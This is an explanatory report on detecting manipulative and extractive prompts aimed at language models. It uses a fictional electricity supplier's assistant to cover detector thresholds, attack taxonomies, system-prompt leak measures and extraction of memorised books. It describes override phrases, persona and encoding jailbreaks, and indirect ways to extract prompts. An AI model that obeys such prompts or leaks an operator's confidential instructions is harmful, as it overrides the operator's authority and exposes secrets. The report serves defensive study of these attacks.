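# Detecting manipulative and extractive prompts aimed at language models: definitions, datasets and the limits of prompt-level detection

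## Where a prompt detector sits and what it decides

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Companies build applications on these models, including customer assistants, search tools and coding tools. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that users usually cannot see. The user then types a user prompt.

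Most user prompts are ordinary requests, but some are attacks. A manipulative prompt is written to make the model depart from instructions or limits that the person typing has no authority to change. An extractive prompt is written to obtain something that the model or its operator would otherwise withhold. Many developers therefore run each prompt through a detector, a program that labels it an attack or harmless, before it reaches the model. Research on detectors mostly uses the terms "prompt injection", for text meant to replace or override an application's instructions, and "jailbreak", for a prompt meant to get past a model's safety limits.

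### An assistant and six prompts

A fictional electricity supplier has an assistant on its website for customers, its own staff, and outside developers who connect to its metering service. In the system prompt, the supplier tells the model to answer questions about tariffs, bills and metering, and to quote the published refund rules when asked. The prompt also allows the model to offer a discount of up to 12 per cent to customers who are about to leave, but the model must keep that limit confidential because a customer who knew it would ask for the full discount.

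Six prompts arrive:

- (A) A customer asks why the March bill is higher than the February one.
- (B) A user tells the assistant to drop its rules and answer without them.
- (C) A user asks the assistant to print its hidden instructions.
- (D) A customer asks which refund rules apply after a cancelled contract.
- (E) A trainer who is preparing a staff course asks how override attacks on assistants work.
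- (F) A developer asks for help with an encoded string that the metering service returned.

Prompts B and C are attacks, and the other four are harmless. Of those four, D, E and F are benign lookalikes, which means they share words or structure with attacks. D mentions rules, E describes what B does, and F contains encoded text.

### From the text box to the answer

When the customer sends prompt A, the application passes the text to the detector as a single string. In the setup that *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses to compare detectors, a prompt that the detector labels an attack goes no further, and one it labels harmless goes on to the model unchanged.

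The application then puts the system prompt and the user prompt into a list of messages and gives each a role, such as "system" or "user". Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a software library for running language models, explains that the model cannot take in a list, so the software converts it into one sequence of tokens, often adding control tokens that mark where a message starts and who wrote it. Each model learns these markers in training, and two models trained from the same base model can use different ones.

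In OpenAI's documented format for its gpt-oss models, each message consists of an opening marker, the role, a marker for the start of the content, the content and a closing marker. Each marker has its own number in the model's vocabulary. The "developer" role holds what most people call the system prompt, while the "system" role holds settings such as the current date. For prompt A, the model would receive the settings, the supplier's instructions with the 12 per cent limit, the customer's question, and finally the opening of an assistant message. The model then generates the rest of that message, which is the answer. When the customer asks a second question, the application sends the earlier exchange again with the new question at the end.

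So the confidential limit and the customer's words sit in the same sequence, perhaps a few hundred tokens apart.

### Why a single stream makes manipulation possible

Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares language models with the older telephone network, which carried control signals and voices on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A new signalling system, standard from the 1980s, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel.

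SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases. An attacker types a command in SQL, the language of database queries, into a form field, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text so that the database can never interpret it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models have no equivalent protection. A model only predicts the next token and draws no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, or mark which text is data, but these methods add the distinction to a technology that doesn't have it built in. He concluded that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

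Conventional models don't separate instructions from data even in how they represent text. They turn each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and *ASIDE* (2025) points out that this embedding is the same whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. It proposes changing the architecture to rotate the embeddings of data tokens, which gives the model a signal of each token's function from the start.

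For user prompts, though, separating instructions from data would solve only part of the problem. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested models with the system prompt as the instruction and the user prompt as the data, and found that better or larger models did not separate the two more strongly. The paper calls this split a proxy, because developers also train chat models to respond to users' commands. The supplier's customer is supposed to give instructions, such as "explain this charge", and a model that treated everything in the user prompt as inert data would be useless as an assistant. The supplier needs a model that follows the customer's instructions unless they conflict with the supplier's.

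Model developers call this ordering an instruction hierarchy. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes it as ranking the system prompt above the user, the user above the conversation history, and the history above tool output. OpenAI's documentation gives a similar order for gpt-oss. The ranking comes mostly from training, so models have a strong tendency to follow it but don't always do so. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the characteristic failure, in which the model gives too much internal weight to the user's request and follows it over the system prompt. Prompt B depends on that failure, and the detector is meant to stop B before the model has to resolve the conflict.

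### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

Most detectors produce a score between 0 and 1, which developers read as the estimated probability that the prompt is an attack. In Meta's documentation for Llama Prompt Guard 2, a widely used open detector, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and an explicit demand to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. The detector processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan each one.

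The application flags a prompt if its score reaches a chosen threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) uses a common method to choose it, which is to run the detector on harmless prompts and set the threshold so that about 1 per cent of them score above it. With the paper's 399 harmless prompts, that means about four false alarms.

The example below applies two thresholds to the supplier's six prompts. The scores are invented and more spread out than real scores tend to be.

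| Prompt | Correct label | Score | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bill) | harmless | 0.01 | passes | passes |
| B (drop the rules) | attack | 0.99 | flagged | flagged |
| C (print the instructions) | attack | 0.90 | flagged | passes |
| D (refund rules) | harmless | 0.30 | passes | passes |
| E (trainer) | harmless | 0.93 | flagged | passes |
| F (encoded string) | harmless | 0.55 | passes | passes |

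The lower threshold catches both attacks but also flags the trainer's prompt, E. The higher one lets E through but misses C, which is an attack. No threshold classifies all six prompts correctly, because E scores higher than C. Moving the threshold trades false positives against missed attacks, and only a better detector would score C above E.

A detector's training labels determine what its score measures. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the description published with the larger version of the detector, the "malicious" label covers explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful or likely to work. Prompt B fits that definition exactly. If Prompt C only asks to read the instructions, it doesn't try to override them, so a detector could apply the definition correctly and still let it through.

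Flagging a prompt is also a separate step from blocking it. Microsoft's Prompt Shields service checks user prompts for developers on its cloud platform. For each request, Microsoft reports whether the service detected an attack and, separately, whether it filtered out the prompt. A developer can set the service to "annotate", which records the detection and lets the prompt through, or to "block". Microsoft suggests "annotate" to developers who see too many false alarms.

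Every prompt ends up in one of four groups: attacks flagged, attacks passed, harmless prompts flagged and harmless prompts passed. Suppose the supplier's staff check 200 prompts by hand and find that 20 are attacks.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless prompts | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

Three rates summarise the table:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 16 / 20, or 80 per cent.
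- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: 9 / 180, or 5 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks: 16 / 25, or 64 per cent.

The nine false alarms affect both the false-positive rate and precision. The false-positive rate is the chance that the assistant turns an ordinary customer away, which is 5 per cent here. An employee who reviews flagged prompts needs to know the precision, the share of those prompts that are real attacks. More than a third of them are not. If the supplier raises the threshold so that the detector flags 12 attacks and 3 harmless prompts, recall falls to 60 per cent and the false-positive rate to 1.7 per cent, while precision rises to 80 per cent. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of incoming prompts that are attacks, which is 10 per cent here and may be far lower in real traffic.

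Recall and the false-positive rate move together, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. Meta reports that its 86-million-parameter detector has a recall of 97.5 per cent on English prompts at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent for the previous version at the same false-positive rate. Meta measured both on a private test set, so outsiders cannot repeat the results.

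A missed attack also affects the supplier, at least at first, while a false alarm affects the customer. Shire and Kim point out that a false alarm is final, unlike a model's refusal. Someone whom the model refuses can sometimes rephrase and get an answer, but a prompt blocked at the gateway never reaches the model.

### What the detector has no access to

Shire and Kim define detectors that each read one input string, keep nothing between requests, and receive no output from the model. Real products vary, but this is the basic form of prompt-level detection. It leaves out a lot of information that a human reviewer would ask for.

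The detector has no information about who sent a prompt or why. If one of the supplier's engineers sends prompt C to check which version of the instructions is live, the request is legitimate, but it gets the same score as the attacker's because the text is the same. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, make this point about instructions inside documents. An instruction to send a report to a certain address is content if the user asked for a summary, and a valid command if the user asked the model to carry out the document's instructions. Their scheme for classifying attacks therefore uses the user's task and the system's policies as well as the suspicious text. With typed prompts, the fact missing from the text is more often the user's authority than the user's task.

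A detector that reads only the user prompt also cannot see the system prompt, so it cannot take into account that this supplier publishes its refund rules but hides its discount limit. Meta concedes that some attacks depend heavily on the application, and recommends further training on the application's own prompts. That could teach a detector to treat questions like D as routine for an electricity supplier, but it would not help in the engineer's case.

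Earlier requests are also missing from the detector's input. A user might learn the discount limit by asking a series of ordinary customer questions, and catching that requires monitoring the whole conversation.

Finally, a prompt detector runs before the model answers, so some systems add a second check on the response. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tests a defence that examines both the prompt and the response, and counts an attack as detected if either check identifies it. On one small open model, ChatGLM3-6B, the prompt check alone detected 93.1 per cent of attacks, and the two checks together detected 93.9 per cent. The gain was small because the prompt check missed few attacks. A response check should help more when the prompt detector is weaker, or when requests look innocent until the answer appears.

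### Getting past the detector and doing harm

An attack that gets past the detector has achieved evasion, but it hasn't yet done any harm. If prompt C gets through, the supplier's discount limit leaks only if the model prints its instructions rather than declining. Shire and Kim count evasion alone as success for the attacker, because they hold that harm depends on the model, its training and the application around it. This definition lets them measure the detector by itself, but it means recall doesn't measure how often the supplier's secrets leak.

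To measure harm, a researcher has to run the attack, read the answer and apply a rule for what counts as success. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of detection from a model's internal signals, does not count an attack as successful if the answer only quotes, describes, translates, warns about or refuses the injected instruction. By that rule, a model that answers prompt B by explaining that it cannot drop its rules has resisted the attack, even though its reply repeats the attacker's words.

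Biswas ran such a test with instructions planted in documents, using two small open models with no other protection. The detectors missed most of the attacks that worked. The attacks they missed worked about as often as those they flagged, so a low score did not indicate a weak attack. Results may well differ for typed prompts and larger models.

For the supplier, the number of successful attacks is the product of three quantities:

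successful attacks = attacks sent × (1 − recall) × share of missed attacks that the model obeys

If a detector with 80 per cent recall faces 20 attacks, four get through, and if the model obeys one in four of those, one succeeds. The supplier could halve that expected number by raising recall to 90 per cent or by using a model that obeys one in eight. Raising recall by lowering the threshold would turn away more customers like the trainer. This calculation also leaves out leaks that no attacker caused. The model might mention the 12 per cent limit while answering prompt A, even though the detector was right to pass a question about a bill.

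## What makes a prompt manipulative

Prompt B, which tells the supplier's assistant to drop its rules, is manipulative because only the supplier may change those rules. A detector has only the prompt's wording, so its builders must turn a definition based on authority into labels for text. Builders do this in different ways, so their detectors flag different prompts.

### Goal and technique

An attacker's goal may be to override the application's instructions, to unlock content that the model's safety training makes it refuse, or to obtain something the operator withholds. The technique is how they word the prompt to achieve that goal: a command, a false context, a persona for the model to play, persuasion, or a disguise such as encoding.

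The same technique can serve different goals. In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) attacked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with two goals. In "goal hijacking" the attacker replaces the application's task with another, and in "prompt leaking" the attacker gets the model to print the application's instructions. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Perez and Ribeiro used the same approach for both and changed only the text in the user's field. A detector therefore can't identify the attacker's goal from the approach alone.

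It can't tell whether there is an attacker, either, because every technique also has honest uses. At the electricity supplier they might look like this:

| Technique | Manipulative use | Honest use |
|---|---|---|
| Command | A user orders the assistant to stop following the supplier's rules | A customer tells the assistant to disregard the meter reading in her last message |
| False context | A user pretends to be an engineer with permission to see the discount limit | A customer asks what she would pay if she owned an electric car, which she doesn't |
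| Persona | A user asks the assistant to play a character with no limits | A trainer asks it to play an angry customer so that staff can practise |
| Persuasion | A user invents a family emergency to learn the discount limit | A customer in real difficulty explains it and asks for more time to pay |
| Disguise | A user encodes a request that the assistant would refuse in plain text | A developer pastes in an encoded string from the metering service (prompt F) |

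### Injection, jailbreak and harmful request

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside published examples. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore that request and output something else, and GPT-3 followed it. GPT-3 did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such tricks.

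Willison traced the problem to developers joining their own instructions and the user's text into a single string when they used GPT-3. Programs vulnerable to SQL injection build their database queries the same way, hence the name "prompt injection". He also found that an injected command could make the model output the developer's instructions. Twitter users soon did this to a recruitment company's bot that replied to posts about remote work. The bot answered that its instructions were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work.

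Willison worried that a stranger could take control of someone else's application, although none of this output was dangerous. "Jailbreak" usually refers to bypassing the model's safety limits, but writers disagree about how the term relates to "prompt injection".

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks security risks, has changed how it relates prompt injection to jailbreaking. An earlier version of its entry, *LLM01*, said that direct prompt injection was "also known as 'jailbreaking'" and occurred when a malicious user overwrote or revealed the system prompt. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* notes that people often use the terms interchangeably, but makes jailbreaking one form of prompt injection. It defines injection as using specific inputs to alter the model's behaviour, which can include bypassing safety measures. According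 to Real Python, a programming tutorial site, OWASP distinguishes a jailbreak as an attack whose inputs cause the model to disregard its safety protocols entirely. Prompt injection ranked first for the third year in a row in the edition of OWASP's list published on 4 August 2026, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports relatively few recorded incidents.

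The benchmark organisation MLCommons also treats a jailbreak as a kind of injection. Its current jailbreak paper, *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), defines a jailbreak as a prompt that a user writes to circumvent safety constraints and induce restricted behaviour. Other prompt injections may change only the model's task.

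Two other definitions distinguish jailbreaks from injections differently. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes them by technique. A jailbreak disguises a malicious request as a harmless one, while an injection disguises the user's text as instructions from the system. Real Python distinguishes them by structure. An injection exploits the joining of untrusted text to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. A jailbreak typed into a bare model with no system prompt is therefore not an injection under Real Python's definition, because there is no trusted prompt to join it to, though it is one under OWASP's 2025 definition.

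A developer comparing two detectors therefore needs to check how the makers of each define an attack. Prompt B may count as a "jailbreak" in one product and an "injection" in another.

A plainly harmful request is different from both. For example, a user might ask the supplier's assistant outright how to make an electricity meter record less than the true consumption. The user wants help with theft but has not tried to change the assistant's instructions or trick it, so the assistant can simply refuse.

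| | Asks for harmful content | Asks for nothing harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulative** | Puts the meter question to an invented character with no limits (jailbreak) | Orders the assistant to abandon the supplier's rules and write poems (prompt injection) |
| **Not manipulative** | Asks the meter question outright (harmful request) | Asks why the March bill is higher (prompt A) |

Maple and colleagues make the same distinction with the words "hazard", a potential source of harm, and "attack", a strategy for bringing the harm about. Several attack mechanisms can lead to the same hazard, and one mechanism can lead to many. A manipulation detector that passes the outright meter question is correct by its own definition, so the supplier has to rely on the model to refuse the question or on a separate filter for harmful content.

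### Four criteria applied to six prompts

A labeller could decide whether a prompt is manipulative by its wording, its author's intent, a claim to authority that the author lacks, or its effect on the model. Applied to the supplier's six prompts, these criteria give different answers:

| Prompt | Suspicious wording | Intent to get round the rules | Claim to authority the author lacks | Unwanted effect on the model |
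|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bill) | no | no | no | unlikely |
| B (drop the rules) | yes | yes | yes | if the model obeys |
| C (print the instructions) | yes | yes | implied | if the model prints them |
| D (refund rules) | slight | no | no | unlikely |
| E (trainer) | yes | no | no | if the model takes the description as an order |
| F (encoded string) | yes | no | no | if the decoded text contains an order that the model follows |

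**Suspicious wording** is the only one of the four that a detector can observe completely. It catches B and C, but it also flags harmless prompts that look similar and misses attackers who write like ordinary customers. A better version would be based on what the words do in the prompt, since B gives an order and E is a question about how such orders work. Shire and Kim used a rubric of this kind in an audit of harmless prompts. It separated explicit attempts to override, redirect or manipulate the model from discussion of security with no override instruction.

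Judging by **intent** gives the right answer for all six prompts, but only because the example states what each author wanted, which the detector doesn't know. Human reviewers can also find intent hard to determine, for instance when a bored customer pastes in a trick from a web forum to see what happens. Maple and colleagues include intent in their definition of a jailbreak but classify prompts solely by observable properties, so two annotators who know nothing about a prompt's author can reach the same answer.

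**A claim to authority** comes closest to explaining what is wrong with prompt B, in which the customer gives an order that only the supplier may give. A detector could learn to recognise users who claim to be administrators or give orders about the system's own rules. But the text doesn't show whether the user has that authority, just as the text of prompt C doesn't show that the engineer has a legitimate reason to send it. An application could partly solve this by checking the user's login and passing the user's role to the detector. Ordinary customers also often overstep their authority. A customer who writes "you must cancel this fee" has no power to cancel it, but the supplier would not want to block such a complaint.

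OWASP's definition, as reported by the security news outlet SC Media, is based on **the effect on the model** and covers any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. This suits an organisation that is counting harm, but not a detector that runs before the model answers. The label would also depend on the model. Prompt B would be an injection against a model that obeys it and harmless against one that declines, so a dataset labelled by effect would go out of date with every new release. Even prompt A would count as an injection if the answer happened to leak the discount limit.

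In practice, a prompt detector works from the prompt's wording, including any claims the user makes, so it can estimate intent and authority only to the extent that they correlate with the text.

### Sorting attacks into six subtypes

PIDS-Bench, Shire and Kim's benchmark, contains 18,363 injection prompts in its main collection, divided into six subtypes:

| Subtype | What the prompt does | Share |
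|---|---|---|
| Direct override | Explicitly tells the model to disregard earlier instructions and behave differently | 29% |
| Contextual manipulation | Builds a false context to redirect the model without an explicit override | 24% |
| Role-play attack | Uses a persona or fiction to get round instructions | 15% |
| Data exfiltration | Tries to obtain protected content or the system's context | 13% |
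| Tool injection | Places instructions in the parameters of a tool call or in the data a tool returns | 10% |
| Encoded attack | Hides instructions through encoding or character substitution | 9% |

The list mixes attackers' goals, such as data exfiltration, with techniques for achieving them, such as role-play and encoding. Tool injection is defined by where the text appears, and much of it is outside what users type. Because a prompt can fit several subtypes, Shire and Kim use a program that checks for them in a fixed order and assigns the first match. The order is direct override, role-play, data exfiltration, contextual manipulation, encoding and tool injection.

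Suppose a user tells the assistant to disregard its instructions and print them. The program classifies this prompt as a direct override, although the user wants to obtain the instructions. The 13 per cent figure for data exfiltration therefore probably understates how many of the attackers wanted protected content, and the 9 per cent figure for encoded attacks is likely to be too low for the same reason. Shire and Kim acknowledge that their rules make the subtypes mutually exclusive, and that one prompt may have features of several.

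To see whether people could apply the definitions consistently, they gave two graduate annotators the same 150 prompts. The annotators worked independently and agreed on 80.7 per cent, or about 121 prompts. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of prompts on which two people would agree if each assigned labels at random, while using each label as often as they did in reality. A kappa of 0 means that the annotators did no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they always agreed. Shire and Kim report 0.758, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.20:

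(0.807 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) ≈ 0.76

The annotators achieved about three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance. On a common scale for interpreting kappa, this counts as "substantial". Still, two annotators with the same written definitions chose different subtypes for about 29 of the 150 prompts.

The figure measures how much the annotators agreed with each other about the kind of attack, not how often they agreed with the program. To determine whether a prompt was an attack at all, which is the more basic question, Shire and Kim accepted the labels in the public datasets that supplied most of their attacks, and did not re-label them. Mistakes in the subtypes do limited damage because Shire and Kim use them only to break down results, never to train a detector, but a wrong attack label would affect both the training and the scores.

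### Sorting attacks by mechanism

Maple and colleagues classify jailbreaks by a single principle, which is how the attacker manipulates one prompt to make the model violate its safety or policy limits. The attacker's purpose and the type of harm play no part. They divide attacks into four families:

- **Perturbation** changes the surface of a request and keeps its meaning, for example through altered characters or a paraphrase. Some attackers edit a single prompt by hand, while others search automatically for changes that they can reuse across many prompts.
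- **Encoding abuse** changes how the text is represented or packaged, for example with an encoding scheme or a structured data format.
- **Overt carriers** are openly worded devices such as direct overrides, role-play and ready-made templates.
- **Composition and ordering** depends on how the attacker arranges the parts of a prompt, for example by placing a harmful request after harmless material or splitting it into fragments.

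They drafted this scheme from existing knowledge, then tested it against attacks from published research and practitioners' reports. When an attack fitted two categories or none, they tightened the definitions, and if that failed, they split or merged categories. They repeated this until every attack in their collection fitted exactly one category.

This strictness matters because a benchmark's results depend on its mix of attacks. If one year's test contains mostly role-play prompts and the next year's contains mostly encoded ones, a model's score can improve without the model becoming any safer. Maple and colleagues argue that well-publicised styles such as role-play tend to dominate informal collections. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues also criticise taxonomies that focus on types of risk and neglect the techniques behind them. They developed their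 own taxonomy after a structured exercise in which participants tried to break models' safeguards.

The two schemes handle mixed prompts differently. For example, a user might ask the assistant to play a character with no limits and add an encoded request for the confidential discount limit. Under PIDS-Bench's rules, nobody has to decide which feature matters most. The program tests for role-play before data exfiltration and encoding, so it labels the prompt a role-play attack if it detects the persona. The result is repeatable, but it depends on the order of tests that Shire and Kim chose.

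Under the MLCommons scheme, the labeller has to decide which mechanism is dominant. If the persona gets the request past the safeguards, the prompt belongs with the overt carriers, and if the encoding does, it belongs under encoding abuse. Two labellers could reasonably disagree, because the choice requires judging how the attack works. Where no mechanism clearly dominates, Maple and colleagues leave the prompt out of the current version. This keeps the categories distinct, but an attacker has no reason to use only one technique at a time, so the omitted prompts may be an important part of the prompts a deployed detector receives.

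The schemes also differ on prompt C, a bare request to print the instructions. It fits naturally under data exfiltration in PIDS-Bench, but it has no obvious place among the MLCommons families, because the user asks for something confidential without using any technique to get it.

Neither scheme helps a labeller decide whether a doubtful prompt is an attack. PIDS-Bench takes that judgement from its sources. In the MLCommons method, the tester applies an attack to a request that already has a hazard label, so nobody has to infer the author's intent. A detector on the supplier's website receives prompts with no hazard label and no record of whether an attack was applied.

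### Persuasion aimed at the model

A user can also try to persuade a model with flattery, an appeal to authority or emotional pressure. Persuasion is the hardest technique to label because it can consist entirely of things that honest people write. Detecting chatbots that manipulate people is a different task, which involves judging the model's answers.

Suppose a customer tells the assistant that it has been kinder than anyone on the phone line, that she is caring for a sick parent, and that a manager has already promised her the best discount. She then asks how large a discount the assistant can give. Her wording is ordinary, and her intent is unknown. The manager's promise is an appeal to authority, but if the promise is real, she has every reason to mention it. The prompt's effect can't be known until the model answers.

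The closest subtype in PIDS-Bench is contextual manipulation, but its definition requires the context to be false. The same prompt from the customer therefore fits the definition if she invented her story, but not if it is true. Maple and colleagues exclude attacks that depend mainly on deceiving people, such as phishing. They mention that "contextual deception" should be distinguished from an explicit override. That term might cover an invented emergency, but it would not obviously cover sincere flattery or a true story told to put pressure on the model.

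A tester can find out whether persuasion changes a particular model's behaviour without settling these questions. The MLCommons method already compares a model's responses to plain requests with its responses after the tester has applied an attack to each one. For persuasion, the tester would send each request once in plain form and once with, say, an emotional appeal, and change nothing else. Suppose the model reveals the discount limit in 2 per cent of the plain conversations and 9 per cent of the emotional ones. The appeal has probably made the difference, provided the tester has run enough of each and the person or program grading the answers is equally reliable on both sets. Maple and colleagues published no robustness scores with their taxonomy because they had not yet analysed how reliable their graders were on each type of attack.

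Even a clear rise in compliance would not prove that the model had failed, because new facts should sometimes change the answer. If a supplier reserves a discount for customers who are about to leave, its assistant should make a better offer to a customer who says she is leaving. The assistant cannot tell from the conversation whether she means it. A customer who lies about leaving has manipulated the assistant into giving a discount, even though the assistant has followed its instructions exactly.

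A detector that blocked such prompts would turn away the customers the discount is meant to keep. The supplier would do better to require evidence that the detector can't provide, such as a cancellation request on the customer's account, before the assistant offers the discount.

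## What makes a prompt extractive

Prompt C, which asks the supplier's assistant to print its hidden instructions, counts as an attack only because the supplier wants to withhold them.

Attackers may want the system prompt, other confidential material the application has given the model, text the model memorised in training, or the model's abilities. A single prompt can be strong evidence that someone wants the system prompt, but it is almost never evidence that someone is copying the model's abilities.

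Users can combine extraction with manipulation, for example by ordering the assistant to forget its confidentiality rule before they ask for the discount limit. But *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) points out that success at one of these goals does not establish success at another. An assistant that obeys prompt B and writes poems might still decline to state the discount limit.

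### Requests for the system prompt

An explicit request directly asks the model to print, show or reveal its system prompt, rules or internal instructions, as in prompt C. Few customers have an everyday reason to ask for this, so the wording is good evidence of extraction. The first stage of AdvGuard, a larger system by Nayan and colleagues, is a detector that checks each prompt on its own to catch such requests early.

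In an indirect request, the user doesn't say what they want. They may ask the model to repeat earlier text, complete a template whose missing part is the system prompt, or explain its behaviour so exactly that it has to quote its instructions. They may also ask for a paraphrase or translation, which reveals the content in different words. Such requests can work because the model can repeat or rewrite its instructions like any other text it receives.

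Ordinary requests can resemble extractive ones. A customer might ask an assistant to repeat an explanation they didn't follow, complete a half-written complaint, or say what it can and can't help with. Nayan and colleagues note that a question about "guidelines" is not malicious in itself, and that a request for "precise wording" may only be a request for clarification. A detector that flagged every request to repeat, complete or rephrase something would block much of an assistant's normal work.

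If the request succeeds, the user may receive the whole system prompt, a few lines of it or an accurate summary. The operator bears most of the harm. According to *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, a 2026 study, a leaked prompt is valuable to an attacker because of the privileged information it contains. The text itself need not be harmful. If the prompt contained only a greeting and the published refund rules, a leak would do the operator almost no harm.

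Leaks seem easy to produce. The same paper cites Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), who found that 92.2 per cent of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions) were vulnerable to system prompt extraction. That figure doesn't show how many of the prompts contained anything worth protecting.

### Measuring a leak

To find out whether an attempt succeeded, a tester compares the model's answers with the true system prompt. Nayan and colleagues count a leak as verbatim, near-verbatim or equivalent in meaning, and they use four measures:

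- **Exact match** requires the reconstructed text to be identical to the system prompt.
- **Substring match** requires the system prompt to appear in one unbroken piece, possibly with other text around it.
- **ROUGE** measures partial overlap by counting the words or short sequences of words that the two texts share.
- **Semantic similarity** compares meaning. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them: (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖). A value near 1 means that the program places the two texts close together in meaning.

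Suppose the supplier wants to protect one 15-word line: "Offer customers who are about to leave a discount of up to 12 per cent." The table compares four possible answers with that line. It measures partial overlap with the simplest version of ROUGE, the share of the line's words that also appear in the answer.

| The assistant's answer | Exact match | Substring match | Words shared | Reveals the limit |
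|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line and nothing else | yes | yes | 15 of 15 | yes |
| The line inside a longer answer | no | yes | 15 of 15 | yes |
| "The most I can take off your bill is 12 per cent." | no | no | 3 of 15 | yes |
| "Offer customers who are about to leave a discount of up to 5 per cent." | no | no | 14 of 15 | no |

The third answer reveals the whole secret but shares only three words with the line. The fourth shares every word except the number, so it gets the limit wrong. Semantic similarity might not help much, because the fourth answer would probably still score very high.

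A tester can instead ask a language model to judge whether an answer discloses the protected content. *PSM* (2025), which proposes a way to rewrite system prompts to leak less, uses such a judge. In one test on synthetic system prompts with no added defence, the judge counted 27 to 59 per cent of attempts as successful, depending on the model. A judge told that the discount limit is the secret could recognise the third answer as a leak, although it can also make mistakes.

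Testers also need to decide which parts of the system prompt are confidential. The supplier's assistant should answer prompt D by quoting the published refund rules. If the system prompt also contains those rules, a tester who measured overlap with the whole prompt would record a good answer as a partial leak. The supplier should mark the confidential lines first and compare answers only with those.

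### Secrets and personal data in the context

The context is everything the model receives as input, including the conversation so far, documents the application has looked up and results from other software. To answer prompt A, the supplier's application might add the customer's address and her last twelve bills to the context. A careless developer might also have put the password for the metering service in the system prompt.

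OWASP's 2026 list of risks reflects this wider target. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP renamed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure" so that the entry covers any context not meant for users that an attacker can read back. Sensitive information disclosure is a separate entry, ranked second according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

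The user may ask for a password, another customer's address or the contents of an internal document. A single short answer can be enough to cause harm, whereas someone who wants to copy a service may need most of its system prompt. Such an answer can also harm someone who never used the assistant, such as a customer whose address the assistant gives to a former partner.

Some extractive prompts are easy to recognise because they name a secret, as when a user asks for the metering password. The same is true of prompts from online games that challenge players to get a password out of a model, and these games supply some of the labelled data for detectors. But "Which address do you have for my account?" is a routine question when the account holder asks it and an extractive one when an impostor does. The text doesn't show which it is, as with the engineer who sends prompt C.

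The application can solve much of this problem by checking who is logged in and loading only that person's records. The model then can't reveal another customer's address, regardless of the prompt.

### Memorised training data

A prompt can also extract information that isn't in the context, because a model can learn passages of its training data so thoroughly that it reproduces them. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe memorisation as the encoding of specific training data in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Extraction means prompting the model to reproduce that data word for word, or nearly so.

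In the usual test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data. If the model generates the other 50 exactly, the passage counts as extracted. This works less well on chat models, which are trained to converse and tend not to continue a passage.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT using repetitive prompts unrelated to the text it returned. The longest verbatim passage was slightly over 4,000 characters. Ahmed and colleagues describe this as a weakness of earlier versions of ChatGPT. Developers have since worked on refusals and other safeguards against leaks of training data, while researchers have turned to extracting much longer texts.

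Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 to see how much of thirteen books they would reproduce. They wanted to avoid counting chance resemblances, so they accepted only nearly identical passages of at least 100 words:

near-verbatim recall = words in accepted passages / words in the whole book

The researchers extracted 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 without a jailbreak. They needed a jailbreak to extract 95.8 per cent from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Even 4.0 per cent of the novel was about 3,200 words. As a check, they also tried a novel published at the end of July 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on it, and the extraction failed on all four.

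Most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. The published figures mostly come from the most successful run for each book and model, and the settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the four. They do show that safeguards on commercial products didn't reliably prevent long extractions in 2025.

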